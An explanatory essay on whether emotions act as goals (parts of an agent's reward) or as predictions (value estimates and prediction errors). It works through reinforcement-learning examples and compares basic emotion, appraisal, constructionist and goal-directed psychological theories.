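# Are emotions goals or predictions? Theory, evidence and the design of general agents

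## What does it mean to ask whether an emotion is a goal or a prediction?

Emotions such as fear, joy and anger influence what people and animals do. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have proposed many accounts of how, and one way to sort them is to ask whether they treat an emotion as a goal or a prediction. An emotion is a goal if a creature seeks or avoids it for its own sake, and a prediction if it is an estimate of how well things will go by some other standard. On the first view, a person avoids a dark alley because being afraid is itself bad. On the second, the fear is an estimate that the person may be robbed or injured there, and that harm is what matters.

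Reinforcement learning has exact terms for both goals and predictions. It is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many of its methods grew out of research on animal learning, and neuroscientists have since used them to model parts of the brain's reward system.

### Reward, value and prediction error

An agent is anything that observes its situation, chooses an action and then faces a new situation. Robots, chess programs and rats in mazes are all agents. The situation is the agent's state, s. After each action the agent receives a reward, r, a number that scores what has just happened. Rewards can be negative. The agent's objective is the total of these rewards over time, and most researchers make later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, once for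 every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of −10 delayed by two steps counts as −8.1.

Reward alone is a poor guide to action, because the consequences of an action often come late. A good chess move earns nothing until the game ends. Most reinforcement learning agents therefore also estimate the value of a state, which is the total discounted reward they can expect from that state onwards:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

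The E stands for the average over everything that might happen, given how the agent behaves. Sitting in a dentist's chair has a low reward but, for someone with a bad tooth, a high value. Rewards come first logically, because without them there would be no values to estimate, but agents base their decisions mostly on values.

An agent can improve its estimates without waiting for the final outcome. One step later it has a reward in hand and a new state, s′, with an estimate of its own. The prediction error is the reward received, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value expected before:

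δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If δ is positive, things have turned out better than the agent expected, and it raises its estimate for the old state by some fraction of δ. If δ is negative, it lowers the estimate.

### Two readings of fear

The component reading places an emotion in r. Fear then lowers r directly, as a wound or a lost meal does, and the agent avoids fear for its own sake. The predictive reading places an emotion in V or δ. Fear is then a low estimate of future reward, and relief or disappointment is a correction to that estimate. Both readings can be true, for different emotions or for different parts of the same one. For example, LeCun's (2022) proposal for autonomous machines assigns pain, pleasure and hunger to a fixed module that scores present discomfort, and fear and elation to a trainable module that predicts future discomfort.

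An agent can take two routes home. The short route passes a dog at a gate, and the long route avoids it. The long route has a value of 0. The short route saves time worth +1, but the dog bites with probability 0.2 and a bite has a value of −10, so the expected loss from being bitten is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

Suppose fear is only that prediction of −2. Walking past is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, and the agent takes the long way. Then it learns that the dog now wears a muzzle. The chance of a bite drops to zero, which removes the −2 and therefore the fear, and the agent walks past for +1.

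Now suppose that seeing a dog also carries a penalty of 2, whatever the dog does. The muzzle removes the expected bite but not this penalty, so walking past is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the agent still goes the long way round.

| | Dog without a muzzle | Dog with a muzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Fear is only a prediction | 1 − 2 = −1: long way | 1 − 0 = +1: walks past |
| The sight of a dog also costs 2 | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3: long way | 1 − 2 = −1: long way |

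The second agent's detour is correct given its objective, and no further information about dogs would change that. The first agent, however, would be making a mistake if it kept avoiding a dog it knew to be harmless.

In the same example, relief might correspond to a positive prediction error, δ. Suppose the first agent does not yet know about any muzzle and has gone too far down the street to turn back. The walk is short enough to set γ to 1, and the value of the agent's situation is −1. If it gets past unbitten, δ = 1 + 0 − (−1) = +2. If the dog bites, δ = (1 − 10) + 0 − (−1) = −8. Safe passages are four times as common as bites, so the errors cancel out on average, as they should when the value estimate is correct. If the agent notices a muzzle halfway along, the value rises from −1 to +1 and δ is again +2, although nothing has happened to the agent yet.

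The component reading still involves prediction. An agent that receives a penalty at the sight of a dog will learn to expect it, so the corner of the street acquires a low value too, and the agent anticipates fear much as it anticipates bites. If the penalty depends on seeing the dog, the agent can also avoid the penalty of 2 by shutting its eyes at the gate. The purely predictive agent gains nothing by doing this, since the dog bites just as often.

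The muzzle separates the two readings only if the agent's estimate has taken it into account. An estimate that adjusts slowly will also keep the agent away for a while, and one that cannot adjust will keep it away permanently, so an observer may find the two readings hard to tell apart.

Researchers who build emotions into learning machines have used both readings. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, reviewed 52 papers and described emotions as tied to features of the agent's decision problem, such as its value function. A later survey, *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025), covers agents that receive emotional variables as reward, which implements the component reading. It also covers a model that uses prediction updates to compute how sudden an event is, how relevant and helpful it is to the agent's goals, and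 how much power the agent has over it. *Artificial Emotion* (2025) draws a slightly different distinction, between emotions that serve as goals and emotions that serve as "conditioning variables", which are states that shape behaviour and may or may not be predictions.

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) is a recent example of the predictive reading. The researchers wanted human teachers to notice when a robot that keeps failing is still learning. Their signal, Insight, is the average size of the last few prediction errors, five in their experiment. They ignore whether each error is positive or negative, arguing that a pleasant surprise and a disappointment of equal size involve equal amounts of learning. By that measure, a bite, at 8, would count four times as much as a safe passage, at 2. They tested the signal on a simulated cleaning robot that earned 0.5 for each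 patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. The robot earned nothing for Insight itself. The experiment shows that an engineer can build an emotion-like signal entirely out of prediction errors, but it isn't evidence that animal emotions work that way.

### Innate or learned is a separate question

One view is that an animal is born with its objective and learns its predictions. *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2025) builds a model roughly along these lines. A primary utility function, present from the start, scores raw sensations such as a sweet taste as good or bad. A secondary one develops through experience, as concepts that were active at the same time as a sensation acquire some of its score. Pain and savouring belong to the primary function, fear and craving to the secondary. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement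 Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes the usual correspondence with animals in similar terms, matching the algorithm's reward to the primary rewards that evolution has hard-wired and its value function to the secondary rewards that an animal learns.

Innate quantities are often part of the objective, but the definitions don't require it. "Innate" describes where a quantity came from, and "part of the objective" describes what it does. An innate or a learned quantity can therefore be either part of the objective or outside it.

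| | Part of the objective | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Innate** | Pain; a sweet taste; exploring for its own sake | A low value for snakes before any encounter with one; starting estimates that a programmer supplies |
| **Learned** | Money, for a miser who would go on hoarding it if it bought nothing | Fear of a particular dog after a bite |

The table includes exploration because psychologists once classified it differently. Clark Hull's drive theory, which Singh and colleagues summarise, traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or to things an animal had learned to associate with relieving them. On that theory, curiosity had to be a learned prediction of food, drink or safety. But hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach it. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window.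 Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring brings rewards. The chance to explore also continues to motivate animals without further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward loses its effect unless the real reward keeps following it. Singh and colleagues conclude that the motive to explore is built in, and the evidence they cite supports this well.

Innate predictions are easiest to see in software. A programmer who wants a chess program to value captures can add a reward for each captured piece, but the program may then learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game. The programmer can instead leave the reward alone and give captures high starting values, which the program can revise with experience. In the same way, an agent could start with an estimate of −2 for passing any dog and revise it after meeting a few friendly ones.

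It is less clear whether animals inherit estimates of this kind. The usual candidate is fear of snakes. *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a book chapter on the computational side of emotion, points out that people tend to fear snakes and spiders more than cars, although cars are the greater danger in a modern city. This mismatch suggests that the fear has some root in the evolutionary past, but animals might inherit a readiness to learn the fear quickly rather than the fear itself. Wang prefers this second possibility, and holds that evolution prepares some categories for fast learning but nearly all of them start out neutral.

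The remaining cell, learned aims, is the most contestable. The fading of learned rewards suggests a test. If someone stays interested in money after it no longer buys anything, money has become an aim rather than a prediction. The miser seems to pass this test, as does someone who takes in a stray dog as a guard and comes to care about its welfare for its own sake. A sceptic can reply that these are only very durable predictions that nobody has corrected yet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a clearer case, and according to *Artificial Emotion* it has become a standard approach for conversational systems. Developers commonly fit a scoring model to people's judgements and then train the system to score well, so the training objective is itself learned from data.

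### Whose objective?

So far "the objective" has meant the individual's. Natural selection and designers complicate matters, because each brings a standard of its own.

Natural selection has no literal aims, but it favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, and we can treat that as an objective for comparison. Singh and colleagues formalise this by scoring an agent's whole life with a fitness function and searching for the reward function that leads a learning agent to the highest expected fitness. The agent itself only maximises its reward. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) replaces this search with a simulated population. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent, learns during its lifetime to collect more of that reward, has children with slightly mutated reward functions, and eventually dies of hunger or old age.

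In such a world an emotion can be a goal at one level and a prediction at another. An animal cannot observe how many descendants it will have or directly measure the nutrients in most foods, so it has a taste for sweetness. Sweetness is one of the animal's goals, but relative to reproduction, the taste for it is a rough prediction of calories. The fixed penalty for seeing a dog works the same way. If, over many generations, one in five encounters with a dog ended in a bite with a penalty of 10, an inborn penalty of 2 would match the expected damage exactly. That penalty would be an estimate from the species' past, but because it is part of the individual's reward, learning that the dog is muzzled would not change it. An individual that also learned about bites from experience would count the danger twice, which produces the −3 in the first table.

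Two people who disagree about whether fear is a goal or a prediction may therefore be talking about different levels, one about the individual and the other about evolution. The component and predictive readings are claims about the individual, so an account of what fear evolved to anticipate does not decide between them. The interests of an individual and their genes can also conflict. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* gives the example of sexual jealousy, an alarm about the risk of raising another man's child. Raising that child can hinder the spread of a man's genes but may do little harm to the man himself.

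An artificial agent also has a designer. The designer of a cleaning robot wants clean floors and unbroken vases, and tries to express that goal as a numerical reward. If the designer adds a small penalty for coming near a vase, the penalty reflects a prediction about breakage, but it is part of the robot's objective. Even in a good design, the robot's objective can differ from the designer's. An agent with little time or computing power sometimes comes closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one, for much the same reason that animals do better with a taste for sugar than they would by trying to calculate their nutrition.

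### Emotion, feeling, mood and drive

Psychologists do not agree on a definition of emotion. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* adopts a broad one, in which an emotion has several components. In fear, these include a racing heart, a facial expression, a search for ways to escape, a ready-made response such as fleeing or freezing, and the conscious experience of being afraid. A feeling is only the conscious experience. The distinction matters because an estimate of danger could in principle serve its function without anyone feeling it, while a person who takes a sedative before a flight is trying to get rid of the feeling, which does not change the danger.

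The two readings also differ on valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling. The chapter treats valence as a quick, approximate evaluation of a state's value, which makes it a prediction. On the component reading, valence is closer to the reward.

A mood lasts longer than an emotion and needs no particular object, so someone can be irritable all morning without being angry at anybody. A drive, such as hunger, is the gap between an internal quantity and its set point. Engineers who follow Hull often reward an agent directly for closing that gap, so drives fit most naturally into the agent's objective. Pain fits equally well. But many psychologists would not count hunger or pain as emotions, so the clearest examples of the component reading are borderline cases of emotion.

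## What do psychologists agree and disagree about?

Most psychological theories of emotion belong to a few families. Niedenthal, Neta and Wood (2025), in *Emotion*, a chapter in a handbook of social psychology, call four dominant: basic emotion, appraisal, constructionist and functionalist theories. Functionalists classify emotions by what they achieve, so fear is whatever motivates a creature to avoid harm. Their approach combines easily with the others. The psychologist Agnes Moors has proposed another, goal-directed theory, which differs from most of the rest on what causes emotional behaviour.

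Few of these theorists use the language of reinforcement learning. But they do say what emotions respond to and what emotions do, which is often enough to infer whether an emotion would belong in the reward, the value estimate or neither. These inferences go beyond what the theorists claim.

### Basic emotion theory

Basic emotion theorists hold that evolution gave people, and many other animals, a limited set of distinct emotions, each of which helped their ancestors deal with a recurring problem such as predators or spoiled food. The idea goes back to Charles Darwin. Paul Ekman's best-known list, which he based on human facial expressions, has six: fear, anger, disgust, sadness, happiness and surprise. Jaak Panksepp studied animal behaviour and circuits beneath the cortex, and listed seven that he thought all mammals share: rage, fear, lust, care, play, seeking and panic/grief. The two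 lists differ partly because Ekman's method could not detect emotions that have no facial expression.

Carroll Izard's version of the theory gives the largest role to feelings. Izard (2009), in *Emotion Theory and Research*, describes someone who is about to step on a snake. The person senses something long, round and moving, and evolutionarily old parts of the brain respond before the person has identified it. The response includes a feeling of fear, which Izard regards as a phase of the brain's activity, not a later result of it. The feeling helps trigger a fast, almost automatic action, such as jumping aside. If the person then recognises a harmless garden snake, which may take only another 50 milliseconds, the fear gives way to interest, and they might even pick the snake up.

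Izard calls this second state an emotion schema, a feeling that interacts with thoughts, memories and learned skills. In his view, most emotions people have are schemas. Learning can change what triggers a feeling and what a person thinks and does about it, but it cannot create the feeling or alter its quality.

Izard also calls feelings the primary motivation for thought and action, which resembles the component reading but is a weaker claim. Someone might jump because fear is unpleasant and they want it to stop, or fear might simply trigger the jump. Fear is a term of the objective only in the first case, and Izard does not choose between the two. He also suggests that feelings can anticipate events, as when danger leads to fear and fear to safety, which is closer to the predictive reading.

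The snake example fits quite well with the view that fear is a prediction, because new information removes the fear, as the news of the muzzle did for the purely predictive agent in the dog example. But a fixed penalty for unidentified wriggling things would also disappear once the person identified the snake. Ekman's list doesn't settle the question either, because evolution could have supplied a penalty, a starting estimate or a ready-made response.

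### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theorists begin with the fact that people react differently to the same event. Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, gives the example of the 2022 football World Cup final, which Argentina won on penalties. The Argentinian team saw the result as getting something they badly wanted and felt joy, while the French team saw it as failing to get the same thing and felt disappointment.

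Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer are among the theory's leading proponents. In their general account, a person perceives, remembers or imagines an event and evaluates it against their own concerns, often without deliberating. Is it good or bad for me? Did I expect it? Who caused it, can I change it, and was it fair? The combination of answers determines the emotion, which brings bodily changes, an urge to act and usually a feeling. Scherer adds that the evaluation continues, so the emotion can change within seconds. For example, someone who can't find her keys may be furious with her flatmate until she remembers leaving them in a coat.

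Niedenthal and colleagues describe research by Peter Kuppens and others on four appraisals that go with anger: something has frustrated a goal, another person is responsible, the treatment is unfair, and that person seems arrogant or entitled. All four apply when a colleague presents your work as his own. In these studies, the appraisals made anger more likely, but none was necessary or sufficient for it.

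Appraisal theory fits the predictive reading, because an appraisal compares an event with concerns the person already has. Lazarus wrote that "there is no emotion without a goal at stake", which places the goal outside the emotion. Ortony objects that people have emotions about things that cannot be goals, such as the weather on the day of their party or the clumsy play of a team they support. This objection matters little when translating the theory into reinforcement learning, since an agent's reward can depend on the weather even if the agent cannot influence it.

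Relief is the clearest match. Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins describe it as a positive feeling that an undesirable event one had imagined did not happen. Getting past the dog unbitten fits this description, and it produced a positive prediction error. That comparison is an inference, but Niedenthal and colleagues make a similar connection. They suggest that appraisal theories may come to include prediction errors, citing evidence that good and bad feelings depend less on outcomes than on whether those outcomes are better or worse than expected.

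They also hold that drives such as thirst define an organism's current goals and that emotions can arise from departures from those goals. Their examples include fear of coming pain, and anger at someone who spills the last bottle of water on a hot hike. In reinforcement learning terms, the drive would be part of the objective, and the emotion would be part of the value estimate or its correction.

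A prediction error alone is not enough to distinguish one emotion from another. Losing a month's work because a colleague stole it and losing it because a disk failed could be equally bad and equally unexpected, yet the first is more likely to cause anger and the second sadness or frustration. The emotions differ because of who is to blame, and a prediction error expressed as a single number doesn't include that information.

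Appraisal theorists also say little about what happens once the person is angry. Anger can be unpleasant, and that unpleasantness might be a further loss on top of the stolen credit, or it might only reflect that loss. Ortony distinguishes emotions from wants by valence, which he says every emotion must have and wants lack. Even if emotions are not wants, a person could still want to be rid of an emotion.

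### Psychological construction

Constructionists deny that anger and fear are separate evolved states. In James Russell's theory, people are born with core affect, a state that varies along two dimensions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and aroused, so core affect alone cannot distinguish them. When an event shifts a person's core affect, the person interprets the shift using the context and the concepts they learned from their culture. The result is fear in a haunted house and anger in a quarrel with a spouse.

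Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion goes further and makes prediction the basis of all experience. Barrett and Lida explain in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* that the brain receives signals from the body and the world but has no direct access to their causes. It therefore reassembles features of similar past occasions into a set of candidate predictions. Each includes a plan for action, the bodily changes needed to support it and the sensations likely to follow. The candidate that best fits the incoming signals becomes the person's action and experience. Where the signals differ from the prediction, the brain can correct it. If the brain is drawing on past instances of anger, the whole event is an instance of anger.

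In this instance of anger, the person might aim to punish the colleague, remove an obstacle or look powerful enough to deter him next time. Depending on what has worked in similar situations, they might shout, cry, freeze or even smile, and their heart rate will depend on the action. Anger can even be pleasant. Barrett and Lida expect this much variation within every emotion, and meta-analyses of bodily, facial and brain responses have tested this claim. Barrett and Lida also reject appraisal theory's view that appraisals come first and cause the anger. In their view, appraisals describe how the person experiences the situation.

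In Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain predicts sensations and the body's future energy needs, whereas on the predictive reading, emotions are predictions of reward. If a patient expects a white plaster after an injection and gets a blue one, there is a sensory prediction error, but there is no reward prediction error unless the patient cares about the colour. Barrett's theory could therefore be entirely correct even if emotions are not estimates of future reward.

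The two ideas overlap somewhat. Barrett and Lida include value and reward among the features that the brain computes, and they hold that its fundamental task is to regulate the body's energy efficiently. One could infer that efficient regulation is the objective and that an unpleasant feeling is an estimate that regulation is going badly, but Barrett and Lida do not say whether people avoid such feelings for their own sake. Russell's theory also leaves open whether the pleasantness of core affect is a reward or an estimate of value.

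### Moors's goal-directed theory

Moors doubts that emotions form a useful scientific category. She thinks the behaviour people call emotional comes from the same process as most other behaviour. This process starts when a person detects a gap between their situation and one of their goals. The person can try to change the situation, change the goal or reinterpret what has happened. They estimate, usually fast and without deliberation, how likely each possible action is to bring about various outcomes and how much those outcomes are worth. The action with the highest expected utility becomes a tendency to act, and its results feed into the next cycle. Moors accepts that a stimulus can also trigger a response directly, but she gives that route a smaller role than most theorists do.

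In the example of the colleague who takes credit, suppose public recognition has a utility of 8 and a failed confrontation has a utility of −4. If protesting in the meeting succeeds half the time, its expected utility is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. A private email has a 0.8 chance of bringing a partial correction with a utility of 4, and a utility of 0 if it fails, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The person therefore says nothing in the meeting and writes the email. If allies in the room raise the chance of success to 0.9, the expected utility of protesting rises to 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 = 6.8, and the same insult produces an outburst. An observer would probably call the person angry only in the second case, although the same calculation produced both responses.

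Of the theories described here, this one is the closest to reinforcement learning. A goal corresponds to part of the objective, and expected utility corresponds to the value of an action. This correspondence is an inference, and it only partly supports the predictive reading. Predictions drive the behaviour, but anger is not a separate step in the process, so it can't be identified with any particular prediction. The theory is also compatible with the component reading, because feeling calm could be one of a person's goals and would then enter the calculation like any other. The mechanism works the same way whatever a person's ultimate goals are, so it doesn't show whether feelings are among them.

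### Disputes over definition

These theorists disagree partly because they are not all explaining the same thing. *A Categorized List of Emotion Definitions, with Suggestions for a Consensual Definition* (Kleinginna and Kleinginna, 1981) collects 92 definitions, mostly from psychology books, and nine statements that question the concept itself. It sorts all 101 under 11 headings by main emphasis and notes what else each one mentions. Feelings appear in 67, bodily mechanisms in 66, thinking or appraisal in 51, expressive behaviour in 45 and motivation in 38. None of the headings concerns the prediction of future reward, although appraisal comes close.

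The 92 definitions in the collection vary widely in emphasis but don't necessarily conflict. For example, a definition that stresses feelings may be compatible with one that stresses the body. Entries that emphasised several aspects at once rose from 13% of those before 1970 to 44% of those since. Kleinginna and Kleinginna's own proposal continued this trend, describing emotion as a complex set of interactions that can give rise to feelings, thoughts, bodily changes and behaviour. Their definition is compatible with nearly everyone's view, but it does little to separate emotions from other mental processes, a weakness they had noticed in other broad definitions.

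Almost three decades later, Izard asked a group of emotion researchers for their definitions and again found no consensus. He also asked them about the future of the concept. *Descriptive and Prescriptive Definitions of Emotion* (Widen and Russell, 2010) reports that the 26 scientists differed, but on average leaned towards agreeing that the concept is ambiguous, has no status in science and should be abandoned. Izard wanted to keep specific emotions such as fear and anger as scientific terms. Widen and Russell expect these to change or disappear too, and compare them to "constellation", a word astronomers once needed but no longer use as a scientific concept. The sample was small, and Russell had argued for this position since 1991.

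The dispute continues, and much of it now concerns animals and consciousness. *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), a neuroscience news article in The Transmitter, presents the views of 13 experts. They discuss, for example, an experiment in which researchers blew puffs of air at the eyes of mice and of neurosurgical patients. Brain activity showed a brief sensory response, followed by a slower and more widespread state. Some researchers call that state an emotion because it is unpleasant and arousing, outlasts the puff and prompts more than one behaviour. Others call it only an affective state, and keep "emotion" for cases that involve conscious experience or an interpretation of the situation.

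The replies vary widely. One expert would distinguish emotions, which they treat as functional states, from the experience of emotions, so that scientists could study emotions in animals and robots without first explaining consciousness. Another wants to define emotions by the computations involved, and suspects that hunger would then count as an emotion. A third thinks the term "emotion" is too broad to be scientifically useful.

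Ortony argues that researchers should settle what counts as an emotion by agreeing on a definition, as astronomers did in 2006 when they defined "planet" and excluded Pluto. He proposes that an emotion must be about something, matter to the person, feel good or bad, be conscious and be impossible to suppress. He considers bodily changes and facial expressions typical but not required.

How emotion is defined affects whether emotions count as goals or predictions. An unconscious estimate of danger could be an emotion under a functional definition, but not under Ortony's conditions, even if it is accurate and strongly guides behaviour.

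### What a larger survey found

Ekman thought that reports of disagreement were exaggerated. In June 2014 he emailed a short questionnaire to 248 scientists, and 60% replied. Ekman explains in *What Scientists Who Study Emotion Agree About* that he chose scientists who published regularly in selected journals, edited or reviewed for the journal *Emotion*, or had contributed or been invited to contribute to a book on the subject. He left out researchers who use qualitative methods. Because he was a leading basic emotion theorist, he asked Russell, a prominent critic, to check the selection and the questions.

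| Is there compelling evidence for universals in… | Yes |
|---|---|
| any aspect of emotion | 88% |
| signals in the face or voice | 80% |
| the events that trigger emotions | 66% |
| physiology | 51% |
| appraisal mechanisms | 44% |

The 88% figure covers universals in any aspect of emotion, so even a constructionist who thinks everyone is born with core affect could say yes. Agreement falls to about half or less for physiology and appraisal, which matter more for how emotions work.

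When asked about their own research, 49% of respondents chose discrete emotions that combine biological and social influences, 11% chose constructed emotions and 30% said they use both approaches. Ekman also asked which emotions the evidence had established, but only of the 74% who had accepted discrete emotions as at least part of what is basic. Of this group, 91% said the evidence had established anger, 90% fear, 86% disgust, 80% sadness and 76% happiness. Fewer than half said the same of surprise, which is on Ekman's original list. If all the other respondents had been asked and had said no, support for anger would have been about 67%.

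Ekman's and Izard's survey results don't really conflict, because researchers can agree that anger exists and that people in many cultures recognise it, and still disagree about what kind of thing it is. Neither survey included a question about whether emotions are goals or predictions.

### Attempts at convergence

Scherer argues that basic emotion, appraisal and constructionist theorists mostly study different parts of one process. He thinks nearly everyone accepts that a significant event leads to an evaluation, which brings bodily changes, expressions and tendencies to act. Some of this reaches consciousness as a feeling, which the person may then name. Basic emotion theorists have concentrated on the expressions and other responses, appraisal theorists on the evaluation, and constructionists on the feeling and its name.

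Niedenthal and colleagues suggest that the families address different questions. They use a scheme by the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who distinguished how a behaviour evolved, how it develops within a lifetime, what mechanism produces it and what it is good for. Basic emotion theorists mainly address how emotions evolved, constructionists how they develop, appraisal theorists what mechanism produces them and functionalists what they are good for. Walking shows how the answers might fit together. Toddlers discover much the same efficient gait by trial and error, because they have similar bodies and walk on similar ground. People everywhere might likewise arrive at similar emotions without inheriting each one ready-made.

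This reply deals well with the dispute over whether emotions are evolved or learned, but it doesn't resolve every disagreement. Appraisal theorists say that appraisals cause emotions, while Barrett and Lida say that appraisals describe them. Both are claims about mechanism, and they can't both be right about the same case. Izard's view that thinking cannot create a discrete feeling is also hard to reconcile with the view that people construct such feelings with learned concepts. Barrett and Lida describe the field as a stalemate in which researchers sometimes cannot agree on which experiments would settle a dispute.

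The most ambitious attempt so far is the Human Affectome, a framework by more than 170 authors. According to one of the experts in The Transmitter, it starts from the premise that all feelings exist to keep an organism viable. It then sorts feelings by the concerns they address. Sensations address physiological concerns, emotions what to do about something, moods where things are heading, and well-being how to do best overall. Viability could be read as an objective, and mood as a running estimate of how well the organism is meeting it, though this is again an inference. The framework provides a shared vocabulary more than a way to test competing theories.

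### Common ground, and a question that few have asked

Most researchers accept that emotions usually arise from events that matter to the individual, and that they influence attention, thought and action. They also agree that emotions tend to involve several components, including bodily changes, behaviour and, at least in people, feelings. Izard reports wide agreement that the brain has systems devoted at least partly to emotion. Most researchers allow some role for both biology and learning, and most distinguish emotions from moods and from drives such as hunger, though they draw the boundaries in different places.

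All of this is compatible with emotions being either goals or predictions, and psychologists have seldom tried to decide between the two. One reason is that they have mainly argued about whether certain emotion categories are natural kinds, with firm boundaries in nature. Barrett and Westlin (2021) observe that many scholars have debated this for about a century. The answer would not show whether fear is a goal or a prediction, because an innate or a learned fear could be either.

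Ordinary psychological vocabulary also makes the difference hard to see. "Fear motivates avoidance" is true of both agents in the dog example, and "goal" usually refers to what an emotion serves, such as safety or the return of stolen property. Niedenthal and colleagues define emotions as automatic but flexible responses that prioritise goals, but they leave open whether feeling better is one of those goals.

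A third reason is probably practical. Someone programming an agent has to decide what goes into its reward, whereas a psychologist can study when people get angry and what they do next without writing down an objective. Exceptions include the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce.

*Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, published in Emotion Researcher, illustrates an old thesis of David Hume's with a child who keeps asking "why?". Why go to work, why earn money, why buy tickets to a dog show? The answers end in amusement, joy or satisfaction, or in the wish to avoid sadness and anger. Taken literally, that is the component reading. But a parent who answers "because I enjoy it" may be naming what they ultimately want or reporting a favourable estimate whose basis they cannot see.

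## How could an emotion be a learned prediction?

Suppose a dog growls and then bites, and the bite costs 10. An agent that has never heard a growl expects nothing from it, so its estimate of the situation's value is 0, and the first bite produces a prediction error of −10. The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate, α:

V(growl) ← V(growl) + αδ

With α at 0.5, three bites and one growl without a bite have these effects:

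| Encounter | Value before | Outcome | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Bite | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | −5 | Bite | −5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −7.5 | Bite | −2.5 | −8.75 |
| 4 | −8.75 | No bite | +8.75 | −4.375 |

Every bite does the agent the same harm, but each is less unexpected than the last. In the fourth encounter, nothing good happens to the agent, but the prediction error is large and positive.

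Researchers who treat emotions as learned predictions disagree about which column of this table represents the emotion. Some identify fear with the value, which falls with each bite. Others identify emotions with the errors, and moods with a running average of recent errors.

### Fear as a value

The first of these ideas is about as old as modern reinforcement learning. In 1982 Stevo Bozinovski treated emotion as the total reward an agent expects from a particular action in a particular situation. Moerland and colleagues credit him with using ideas about emotion to develop a precursor of Q-learning, now a standard method. In 2025 the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever similarly compared emotions to value functions.

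However, a single value can hide a danger by combining it with a reward. If the path past the growling dog leads to food worth 12, the path's total value is 12 − 8.75 = +3.25, so an agent that feels fear only when a value is negative won't be afraid. Matsuda and colleagues avoided this by giving their agent a separate value function for fear, which the agent updates when it receives a penalty. Salichs and Malfaz instead defined fear of a situation as the worst value the agent has ever assigned to it. After the fourth encounter, the ordinary estimate rises to −4.375, but the worst value stays at −8.75. This agent never forgets a bad place, which is useful where one mistake could be fatal. But it would also keep fearing a muzzled dog, like the agent with the fixed penalty.

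Another difficulty for value-based accounts is that values have no natural zero. Suppose a designer adds 1 to every reward in a task that never ends, with the discount factor γ at 0.9. Every value then rises by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a growl worth −8.75 becomes worth +1.25. The agent makes the same choices as before, but if fear is a negative value, its fear has vanished. Anyone who equates fear with a low value therefore has to specify what the value is low compared with. Moerland and colleagues point out that this change does not affect prediction errors. The extra 1 in the reward and the extra 9 in the discounted value of the next state cancel the extra 10 in the old estimate.

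### Joy, distress and fear as errors

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions are forms of prediction error, technically called the "temporal difference" error, δ. Joy is a positive error and distress a negative one. Hope and fear are errors that come from imagining what might happen next, and relief and disappointment are corrections to those errors.

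Broekens illustrates the theory with two scenes from a family trip. In one, his six-year-old son has fun climbing rocks. In the other, the boy looks into a deep ravine while his mother holds on to him. Climbing the rocks was objectively more dangerous, but only the mother felt fear, at the ravine. She could imagine her son slipping, and the imagined fall was so much worse than her present situation that it produced a large negative error, which she felt even though she knew nothing had happened. Her son wasn't afraid because he didn't imagine falling. Broekens explains rumination in the same way, since replaying misfortunes repeatedly produces real distress.

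In the fourth encounter with the dog, the error of +8.75 would count as relief. If a stranger unexpectedly gave the agent something worth 8.75, the error would be the same, but it would count as joy because the agent had not been anticipating distress.

The theory makes the surprising prediction that fear of the bite shrinks as the agent learns, whereas on the value-based account it grows. An agent that has just heard the growl can imagine the bite and compare it with the value it already assigns to the growl. After one bite the imagined error is −10 − (−5) = −5, after two it is −2.5, and after three it is −1.25. Broekens accepts this consequence, and holds that a person will feel no fear of an outcome once every step leading to it already reflects how bad it is, as when a habit has formed. This fits people who live calmly beside a busy road, but it fits less well with someone who has had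 the same painful medical procedure five times and dreads the sixth more than ever. The theory does allow for distress when the growl begins, because after three bites the growl makes the agent's value drop from 0 to −8.75. But the drop happens only once, so it would not explain distress that lasts while the dog growls for several minutes.

Broekens also defines emotion quite narrowly. He counts pain as an unpleasant feeling but not an emotion, because its meaning is fixed. Pain never turns into nausea or sweetness, and like hunger, thirst and tastes, it helps to determine the reward. He excludes surprise because it need not be pleasant or unpleasant. He also excludes rage, sexual drive and startle, which he calls "proto-emotions", because they are hard-wired responses that do not depend on evaluating an event. These exclusions make the theory tidier, but they rule out by definition several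 of the states that best fit the component reading.

Broekens holds a strong form of the predictive reading, in which even fear does not drive behaviour. On this view, the mother grips her son more tightly because she has revised her estimate of what might happen, and her fear is an expression of that revision.

### Moods as running averages

A mood lasts longer than any single prediction error. Eran Eldar and colleagues have proposed that it reflects an average of recent errors, with the latest weighted most heavily. Such an average is useful when good and bad luck come in runs. An animal that finds more fruit than expected on several trees in a row can conclude that the season is improving and raise its estimate for trees it has not visited. But if a good mood also makes each new reward seem better than it is, expectations climb too high, and disappointment follows.

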